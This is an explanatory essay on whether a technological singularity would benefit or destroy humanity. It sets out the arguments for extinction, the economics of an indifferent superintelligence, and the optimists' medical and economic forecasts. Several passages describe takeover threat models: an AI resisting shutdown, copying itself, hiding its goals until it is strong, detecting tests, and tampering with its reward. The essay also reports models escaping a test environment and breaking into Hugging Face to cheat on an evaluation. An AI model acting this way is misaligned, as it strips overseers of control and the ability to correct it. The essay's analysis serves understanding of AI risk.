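# Would the technological singularity be good or bad for humanity? Extinction, expansion and who would share the gains

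## What the singularity means and which outcomes are in dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive progress faster than people can follow or control. Most accounts of it involve superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Some researchers expect such a system to kill everyone. Others expect it to cure diseases and enrich people who are alive today, or to open the universe to settlement. Still others expect great wealth that stays with the owners of the machines, and sceptics think no singularity is coming. Several of these forecasts could come true together, and part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "singularity" for several different things.

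### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He started from the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", by which he meant a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design a better one than people can. That machine could then design its own successor, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round makes the next one faster or larger.

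Good wrote that the machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument for the explosion does not depend on this condition, since a disobedient machine can design successors as well as an obedient one, but the condition affects whether the explosion benefits people. Researchers now call this problem alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. That definition does not specify which people, and a machine that obeys its owner perfectly may still harm everyone else.

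In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that we cannot predict what will happen once there are minds greater than ours. He called this point the singularity, a word Stanislaw Ulam had earlier used in reporting a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would outpace people roughly as much as people outpace animals, and at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought this could come about through computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people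 and computers, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also did not share Good's hope that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, writing that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and people to merge with them around 2045. Kahn (2026) writes in *Welcome to the singularity* that this would happen through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Kurzweil gets his dates by extending smooth curves of technical progress, so in his account the change is gradual, even though it ends in a life very different from today's.

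Good's claim is about what would cause a singularity, Vinge's is about how much anyone can know in advance, and Kurzweil's is about when it will happen and what people will become. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. A machine might surpass and baffle people without being able to build a better machine, and people might merge with computers over several decades without machine intelligence ever growing out of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that the modest versions of the three claims support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, a forecast that extends Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts Vinge because it predicts what a greater mind will do. It also contradicts Good, because machines that design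 machines would improve faster than a curve set by human engineers.

Arguments about whether the singularity would be good or bad rest on coarse predictions about what a superintelligence would aim at and who would control it. In its strongest form, Vinge's claim would also rule out these predictions and make the question pointless. Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to illustrate the limit on prediction. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know its next move, but even a weak player can predict that it will win. Vinge made some coarse predictions himself. He named human extinction as one possibility, and he held that people keep "the freedom to establish initial conditions".

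### The declarations of 2026

During 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said so in January and again in July. On 22 November he wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had announced that he and its AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859. Musk named no model in his post and gave no evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice.

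Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, meant something milder when he said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reads the remark alongside Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", which describes a gradual change as new abilities become routine one after another. In the essay, people stay in charge and daily life looks normal. The trouble with this sense of "singularity" is that almost any advance can count as a sign that it has arrived.

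Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, relied on business statistics when they dated the singularity to 1 January in a letter to investors, though they conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the letter in August. Stripe told Kahn that the number of firms incorporating through its service had more than doubled and that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year. AI tools that help one person run a company would produce the same figures without any superhuman intelligence. Stripe also has a stake in the claim, since the letter accompanied its purchase of OpenRouter, a company that routes requests between AI models, according to the Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*.

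*Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) printed a lecture that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gave to the International Monetary Fund in October. He described the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress until people struggle to keep up, and said, "The singularity is here." He quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and expected only "a glut of technical riches" without it.

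Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a more limited claim, that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". Kahn says he made the remark on a Stanford podcast. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, dates it to 20 May, after a Google conference, and adds that Hassabis described AI agents' progress as a dress rehearsal for the singularity.

Shivam reports that most of the researchers Business Insider asked about Altman's claim rejected it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the threshold had not been met and that he doubted Altman believed it had. The month before, Altman had said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Russell's point is hard to dispute if the word has Good's meaning, because the loop of self-improvement is not closed while people still do most of the research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only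 the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, since current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience once in use. He added that people might cross the line without noticing, as someone might while falling into a large black hole.

The writer James Barrat sided with Altman. That July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, and Barrat took this as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had been pursuing a task people gave them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. The breach provides evidence about control, but little about whether AI can design better AI.

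Evidence from November bears more directly on Good's loop. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on some tests as a year earlier. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) attributes the acceleration to AI's growing help with the research. An opinion column is weak evidence about causes, but if it is right, the loop has begun, with people still taking part. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), from 27 November, is consistent with this, since it describes human researchers still setting the agenda and having to make sense of the results. Executives did not agree even after the Riemann announcement. On the day of Musk's post, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, took the same proof to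 mean that superintelligence was close. He also wrote, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), that the path to uncontrolled self-improvement "is not inevitable".

The singularity may well have started by Clark's definition, but by Good's it has started at most in part. None of these declarations shows a system that meets Vinge's definition.

### Extinction and expansion can happen together

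Human extinction and a civilisation that fills the galaxy are answers to two separate questions. The first is whether humans survive. The second is whether expansion occurs, meaning that humans, their descendants or machines from Earth settle other star systems and galaxies. Each question has two possible answers, which gives four cases.

| | A civilisation from Earth spreads | No civilisation from Earth spreads |
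|---|---|---|
| **Humans survive** | People and their descendants settle other star systems, with superintelligent machines building the ships and habitats. | AI ends most disease and poverty, but people remain in the solar system, by choice or because a superintelligence keeps them there. |
| **Humans die out** | Machines kill or outlive humanity, then settle the galaxy for purposes of their own. | Someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, and the machines break down with nobody to maintain them. |

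Machines could spread through space after humans have died out, an outcome that a simple choice between extinction and expansion leaves out. It is called succession when the machines carry on a civilisation of their own. A forecast that AI will reach the stars therefore doesn't imply that humans will survive, and someone who fears extinction may still expect expansion.

Kurzweil's merger is hard to assign to one row. It seems fair to say that humans survive if living people carry on in a partly mechanical form, but not if machines merely replace them. Vinge imagined harder cases, such as human-like programs doing narrow jobs inside much larger minds. He thought these programs might be the nearest thing to humans left.

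Humans could also survive but be disempowered, meaning they lose lasting influence over their own future. A superintelligence might carry people to other stars as passengers, or keep them comfortable on Earth and make every important decision itself. The forecaster Eli Lifland's warning, quoted in The Business Times column, is about this loss of control and could come true without anyone dying. He wrote in November that humanity might lose its hold on its future "within three to 12 months".

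The broader term existential catastrophe covers human extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Extinction counts by definition, even if machines flourish afterwards, although some philosophers deny that being replaced by machines would have to be a loss. Lasting disempowerment would count on most readings. A future in which humanity lives comfortably but never leaves the solar system is harder to classify, because it depends on whether settling the universe was part of what humanity could have become. People who expect the same future may therefore disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

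Many such disagreements stem from a difference over whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of its effects on particular people, usually those who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people add to an outcome's value even if those people would otherwise never exist. Settling distant galaxies over millions of years does almost nothing for anyone now alive, so it matters little on the person-affecting view but may outweigh everything else on the impersonal view. The choice of view can also greatly change the break-even risk, which is the highest probability of extinction at which a gamble on superintelligence still has a positive expected value under stated assumptions.

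### Who gets the gains if humans survive

The table does not show how people fare relative to one another. Vinge expected automation to replace people in ever higher-level jobs until productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Economists track part of this through the labour share, the part of national income that people earn from work rather than from owning capital such as machines, buildings and company shares. Most households live mainly on wages. If machines do the work, the income goes to the machines' owners, so most households would share in it only if ownership were widespread or governments redistributed it.

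Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and superintelligence then triples output to 300. If the labour share falls to 40%, workers as a group receive 120, twice what they had, while owners' income rises to 180. If it falls to 10%, workers receive 30, half of what they had. So even if the wealthy would gain most, it doesn't follow that the poor would gain nothing. These totals don't show how income would be divided among workers, or between countries that own the machines and countries that don't.

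Gains can be unequal whether or not humanity expands, so someone can consistently expect humans to survive, settle the galaxy and share the proceeds badly. Someone who thinks no singularity is coming expects none of the four cases to come about through superintelligence, but still has to consider wages, because AI well short of superintelligence can move income from workers to owners.

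## The case that superintelligence would cause human extinction

I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to serve people if it was docile. Researchers who fear extinction think that nobody yet knows how to build a docile machine, and that one that isn't docile could kill everyone without hating anyone. Nick Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating such a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the cofounder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built, and that everyone would very probably die as a result (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*).

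The argument combines five claims:

1. A system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep itself running.
3. Training gives developers only loose control over the goals a system ends up with.
4. A superintelligence could win a conflict with humanity.
5. People could not correct the first failure.

Here, a system has a "goal" if it reliably chooses actions that bring about some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a misconception that only a conscious machine could be a threat.

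### Intelligence and goals can vary independently

Bostrom (2012) named this claim the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that, with few exceptions, a mind could in principle have any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could apply that skill to curing cancer or to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

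The case for danger has to assume that a system can be highly intelligent without being good, as Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Many philosophers have thought that intelligence and goodness go together. In the Kantian tradition, which David Chalmers discussed in a 2010 paper on the singularity, a more rational being understands morality better and is better able to act on it. If that is right, a superintelligence might treat people better than they treat one another.

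Bostrom can draw on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But his thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that motivate every fully rational being who grasps them, a machine could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, yet the man could arrange his life around it with great skill. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence might recognise what morality requires and not act on it.

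These replies show that an intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, but the argument for extinction needs more than that. Bostrom himself says the thesis is about logical possibility, not how easily anyone could build a given mind. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out a further assumption, that a machine's final goals could be stable and strong enough to override everything else. A machine with weak or shifting goals might be easier to persuade.

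### Most goals make survival and resources useful

According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many kinds of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Stephen Omohundro had earlier called these tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom finds that term misleading because people can pursue a goal without having a drive for it, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

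Yann LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would not want to preserve themselves unless someone programmed them to. Bostrom accepts that a machine might place no value on its own survival, but argues that it would still have a reason to stay on, because it usually cannot finish a task due next year if someone switches it off this year. LeCun's objection is stronger for machines whose tasks end quickly or that have no lasting goals. Developers might prefer to build those, but customers will pay for systems that can run long projects alone.

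A machine with a modest goal could still use far more resources than the goal seems to require. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Every check adds a little certainty, so the machine has reason to continue as long as checking doesn't sacrifice anything it values. Similarly, a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could still harvest other star systems to build computers and defences for that planet.

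Bostrom's reasoning is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals, which he calls a singleton, and that can travel through space using few resources. Agents with equally powerful competitors may find that expansion takes too many resources, or that others already hold everything within reach. He concedes that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would change the machines' incentives. Wanting resources also doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because a machine that needs electricity could buy it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) describes the intermediate goals as "good tricks" that are "not benign", but the claim that they are not benign needs separate support.

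### Training gives loose control

Developers give a modern AI system its goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour they like and letting an algorithm adjust the system until it behaves that way more often. They may reward the wrong thing, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. Or they may reward the right thing while the system acquires a different goal that earns the same rewards, which is a failure of inner alignment.

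A cleaning robot that earns rewards for tidy rooms might come to pursue tidy rooms, its owner's approval, or a high number on its reward counter. The robot behaves identically in all three cases until it gets a chance to tamper with the counter. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward and cite reports on the July attack on Hugging Face among their evidence.

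In 2012, before language models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. His guess looks less secure now that models can discuss human values fluently and often act in line with them. Soares answered this objection in the discussion below his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks a model's ability to predict how a caring person sounds is weak evidence that the model cares. Even if it did care about things close to what people value, he expects those things to diverge from what people value once a very powerful system pursues them to extremes.

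Neither side thinks control is impossible in principle. Bostrom wrote that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They think people need to understand it far better first. The two sides disagree about whether present methods, or methods researchers can develop in time, are good enough.

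### A superintelligence could win

Rendall and colleagues answer the common objection that people could switch a superintelligence off by arguing that it would anticipate the attempt. It could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it on, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests it might send its source code to weak governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Bostrom's book adds that machines have physical advantages over brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips run billions of cycles in that time, and a program can multiply as fast as it finds hardware. A system that expected opposition would also have reason to hide its goals until it was strong enough to win.

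But greater intelligence would not guarantee an AI the power to defeat humanity. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against attacks devised by a superintelligence. Critics of Soares's post doubt that the nanotechnology in many extinction scenarios is physically possible, and some expect the first AI that attacks humanity to be too weak to succeed. Müller objects that Bostrom seems to treat intelligence as a single scale. If it is instead a set of separate abilities, a machine could surpass everyone at engineering and still lack another ability it needs to defeat people.

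Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm them to gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show how far ahead a machine would have to be. Machines need power stations, factories and some way to do physical work, and people control all of these at the start. The claim that a machine could defeat humanity is therefore much more convincing for a system far beyond human ability that has had time to acquire these things than for one only slightly ahead. Before then, there may be a tense period in which people could still win. If people fear losing control and the AI expects them to shut it down, each has an incentive to strike first even though both would rather cooperate.

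### The first failure could not be corrected

Engineers usually learn from disasters. When a bridge collapses, investigators find the cause, and engineers build the next one stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "we get no second chances" with superintelligence, because if it defeated humanity, nobody would be left to investigate.

Good behaviour from weak AI systems is poor evidence about how strong ones will behave. A system with bad goals that is too weak to overpower people has a reason to behave well, because people would retrain it or turn it off if it misbehaved. This weakens the objection that developers will not jump from harmless systems to fatal ones because weaker systems will misbehave first and people can learn from them. Rendall and colleagues report that leading systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. They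 also worry that apparent success will make governments and companies complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done.

The forecast is hard to refute if the decisive test comes only when a machine can already defeat humanity, because people cannot run that test safely in advance. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists, among other critiques of the book, "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Indirect evidence is still possible. Experience with weak systems would be much better evidence if researchers could read a system's goals from its internal workings and found that the goals stayed the same as systems grew stronger.

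### How people would die without malice

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if machines don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants living on land that an engineer, who has nothing against ants, plans to flood for a hydroelectric project.

Soares's post gives more specific examples. A machine that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would leave the Earth to freeze. It might burn plants and animals as fuel to get started faster. It might also kill people on purpose, though still without malice, to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Bostrom writes in a footnote that humans might be threats to a superintelligence and "certainly constitute physical resources".

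Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guessed that killing them would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its plans by closer to a month than a year. If these estimates are right, a machine that cared even slightly about people would have enough reason to let them live. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover could well kill billions, mainly because rapid industrial growth would wreck the human habitat.

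Soares responded that his post was about a machine with no concern for people at all, and that he thinks even slight concern is improbable. The book's supplement, in *Resources for Chapter 5*, treats this as one of its two central points. His answer is consistent, but it means that predicting extinction requires a stronger assumption than predicting loss of control. People lose control of their future if a superintelligence wants something different from what they want, but for all of them to die as a side effect, it must also give their survival almost no weight.

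### When an indifferent machine would keep people alive

Even a machine that gave human welfare no weight might keep people alive because they were useful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) works out when this would happen. He supposes that the machine needs zinc to make paperclips and people own the zinc. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the machine buys the zinc.

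Thompson then removes this protection by supposing that the machine is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move production to a rival's territory, so the machine does better by taking some of their zinc than by seizing it all and driving them out. Even if there are no rivals and people cannot leave, the machine still has reason to tax them, as a dictator taxes his subjects, because people who lose everything this year have little reason to produce next year.

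The choice between taxing and seizing depends on patience. Let S be what the machine gets by seizing everything now, s what it can seize in each later year, and T what it gets each year from a sustainable tax. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit today. It prefers the tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, suppose seizure brings 100 units of zinc now and 10 in every later year, while the tax brings 40 every year. The tax is worth more to the machine if δ is above two thirds, meaning that it values next year's zinc at more than two thirds of this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that making AI systems short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed as a way to limit power-seeking, could backfire.

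In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves and refusing to make more unless the machine pays in advance. The machine will pay if it is patient, but will ignore them if it is not. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the machine and the machine is short-sighted.

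All of this assumes that people produce more for the machine than it could get by replacing them. Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the machine is better than people at everything, its computing power may have more valuable uses than mining, so it gains by leaving mining to people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that a superintelligence could design other AI minds for such work, which would use much less energy than humans.

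Their reply changes the arithmetic. If the machine seizes the mines and staffs them with robots that bring in 60 units a year after costs, it gets more every year than it would from a tax of 40. This holds however patient the machine is, and a more patient machine gains more from the switch. Comparative advantage can show that people and machines gain from trade, but not that people earn enough to cover the land and energy they use. Soares's post makes the same point with horses, whose numbers fell sharply once people had cars. Thompson's argument is therefore most persuasive while a superintelligence still depends on human industry, and Yudkowsky and Soares have the better case after that.

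They think hopes about other uses for people fail in the same way. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* criticizes the view of Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI pioneer who believed a machine with a taste for simplicity would love humans because they are good at simplifying things. It makes the same criticism of Elon Musk's company xAI, which hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would value people for producing truths.

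Thompson does mention one source of restraint unrelated to human labour. The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that a paperclip maximiser might hold back from seizing everything because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs and would then face its own alignment problem, as it might not be able to control them.

The survival Thompson describes might not be worth much. He calls a machine that taxes people a rational autocrat, and extends the same reasoning to a "rational slave-owner" that keeps its slaves productive. He counts both cases as avoiding catastrophe, although they would leave people disempowered.

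### Which claims the conclusion cannot do without

The argument does not depend on machines being malicious or conscious. It also does not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion, although a slower one would give people more time to notice trouble. Nor does it require the full orthogonality thesis, only the weaker claim that great intelligence does not guarantee benevolence.

The case for extinction depends on the claim that developers have only loose control over a system's goals. If they could reliably give a system the goals they intended, Bostrom's two theses would describe machines that nobody had to build, and the remaining danger would come from people who wanted to do harm. The case also needs the convergence thesis, because a strange goal such as calculating pi leads to conflict only if the machine seeks resources or security and people stand in its way. The superintelligence must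 also be able to win that conflict, or people would survive its hostility. If it won, people would largely for that reason have no second chance, but this claim also assumes that they would learn too little from earlier, smaller failures.

Extinction in particular requires a sixth claim, that the machine neither cares even a little about people nor finds them worth keeping. If each of the six claims has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of extinction by this route is about 26%. Near certainty about the outcome therefore requires near certainty about every claim. Yudkowsky and Soares have that near certainty, partly because they see "many roads to ruin" and think that closing one would leave the others open.

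### Why competition would raise the risk

Even if alignment were solved in principle, whoever built the first superintelligence would have to know the solution and take the time to apply it. Rendall and colleagues argue that developers who ignore safety can move faster, so a race favours them. Racing also leaves less time for alignment research and draws money and people away from it. It encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. Companies competing for customers have a similar incentive to loosen restraints.

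The risk also grows with the number of competitors, even if they all mean well. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 40%. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

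States that fear losing to a rival may accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have compared this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think such a loss would be intolerable might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. Even an aligned superintelligence would serve the state that built it, and it might have to compete with misaligned systems that accept no limits.

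Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded the opposite in 2024 and wanted the United States to race. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. This makes sense if the leader is cautious and its rivals are not. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the conditions for this strategy hold. China might start a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence, an American monopoly might empower a dictator at home, and the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. A lead also provides no protection if the leading country keeps racing to preserve it.

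Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip exports. They fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

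## The case that people alive today would gain

The best-known optimists expect machines about as capable as those Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and describe what would follow if those machines served human interests. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about a world in which "everything goes right" with AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. His forecast assumes that AI goes well, so it can be correct even if the case for extinction is strong. Amodei, Altman and Jack Clark all help lead companies that sell AI, which is a good reason to judge their arguments by their evidence rather than their authority.

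### How copies of an expert could speed up research

Clark began his lecture to the IMF by saying that he was a human being, that there was only one of him, and that it had taken him almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. Once a company has trained an AI system that works as well as an expert, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and every copy starts with the full expertise. Clark asked what it would mean to run "hundreds or thousands of copies of me simultaneously", according to Asianet Newsable.

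The copies add research effort, so discoveries come sooner. Some discoveries benefit people directly by curing diseases or making goods cheaper to produce. Others lead to better chips, algorithms or power supplies, which extends Good's loop beyond machine design to factories and power stations.

Altman described the industrial part of this loop in "The Gentle Singularity". If the first million humanoid robots could mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, they could build more robots and data centres. He expected the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. Most goods would then become cheaper too, since wages and expertise make up much of their price.

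Kahn (2025) reports in *Past the event horizon?* that Altman wrote that some scientists already considered themselves two or three times more productive because of AI. Altman imagined researchers doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". He conceded that people using AI to build better AI is only a "larval version" of a system that improves itself unaided.

Clark expects a large effect because research has become less productive. For half a century, he said, most countries have employed more and more researchers while new ideas have become harder to find. Copies of an AI could increase the number of researchers far faster than universities can. He said AI had supplied core insights for proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch, and drugs designed largely by AI were in trials. Anthropic's researchers now produce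 almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

These examples are good evidence that AI can add research effort, and the mathematical ones suggest it can bring discoveries sooner. But mathematicians can check a proof without growing cells or recruiting patients. A drug in a trial is not yet a proven treatment, and ten times as much code may not produce ten times as much progress. There is much less evidence for the later steps, in which discoveries lead to longer lives and cheaper goods.

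### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei made the most detailed case for gains in medicine. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he put their number at 50 million, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He asked how much being smarter would help with a given task, much as economists ask how much more labour or capital would help. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and extra intelligence is equally useless if something else is holding up the work.

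Amodei thinks extra intelligence would help biology a great deal. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

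He supports the guess with the history of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel. He imagines AI choosing experiments and directing robots or people to run them, as well as analysing data.

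If he is right, people alive today could see cures for most diseases, including most mental illness. He also thinks the human lifespan might double, although nobody could confirm that within ten years. Ray Kurzweil goes further in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he expects people who look after their health to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, when medicine adds at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

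The main obstacle is that cells and bodies are slow. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty points out that human cells divide about once a day and that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week. Biologists often cannot tell whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it. An AI would need much better data to predict this, and those data can come only from more experiments. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects.

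Amodei concedes much of this. He is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one, because researchers have to repeat experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. But he argues that many copies of an AI can run many experiments at once, and that cleverer researchers need fewer attempts. McCarty agrees that AI will accelerate biology, but thinks scientists must first make experiments faster and cheaper. They could, for example, replace the standard laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one that divides in under 10.

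Running experiments in parallel helps less when each experiment takes a long time. A thousand laboratories could test a thousand antibiotics in the time it takes to test one, but testing a treatment to prevent dementia would still take years of follow-up. The speedup Amodei predicts is therefore most plausible for diseases that respond quickly to treatment and least plausible for ageing, on which Kurzweil's forecast depends.

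Clinical trials raise the same difficulty. Amodei blames some of their slowness on bureaucracy, but more of it on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need large studies to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because they worked so well, and he thinks two months would have been possible. This is a fair point about strong treatments, but a vaccine trial during a pandemic also produces results quickly because many participants soon encounter the virus, an advantage few other trials have.

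### What the $44 trillion scenario assumes

Kurzweil gave no figure for economic growth in his 2005 book. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he had argued in a 2001 essay that the economy would grow by more than 3.5% a year if central bankers weren't holding it to that limit. In his lecture, Clark cited a scenario in which annual US output rises from about $31 trillion now to about $44 trillion by 2030.

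The scenario comes from Anthropic's own economists, and Clark provided direction for the project. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" change and attaches no probabilities to them. In these scenarios, AI raises output in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% respectively above what it would be without AI. Clark's figure comes from the extreme scenario, in which AI adds about $11 trillion to an economy that would otherwise reach about $33.5 trillion. Growth rises to 15% a year, fast enough to double output in about five years.

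In the model, the economy is a large collection of tasks, each done by workers or capital, whichever is cheaper. AI makes capital the cheaper choice for a growing share of office work. The tasks depend on one another. If one task becomes 10% more expensive relative to another, the economy uses only about 5% less of it relative to the other. Cheap architectural drawings therefore cannot replace builders, and work that AI cannot do limits how much output rises.

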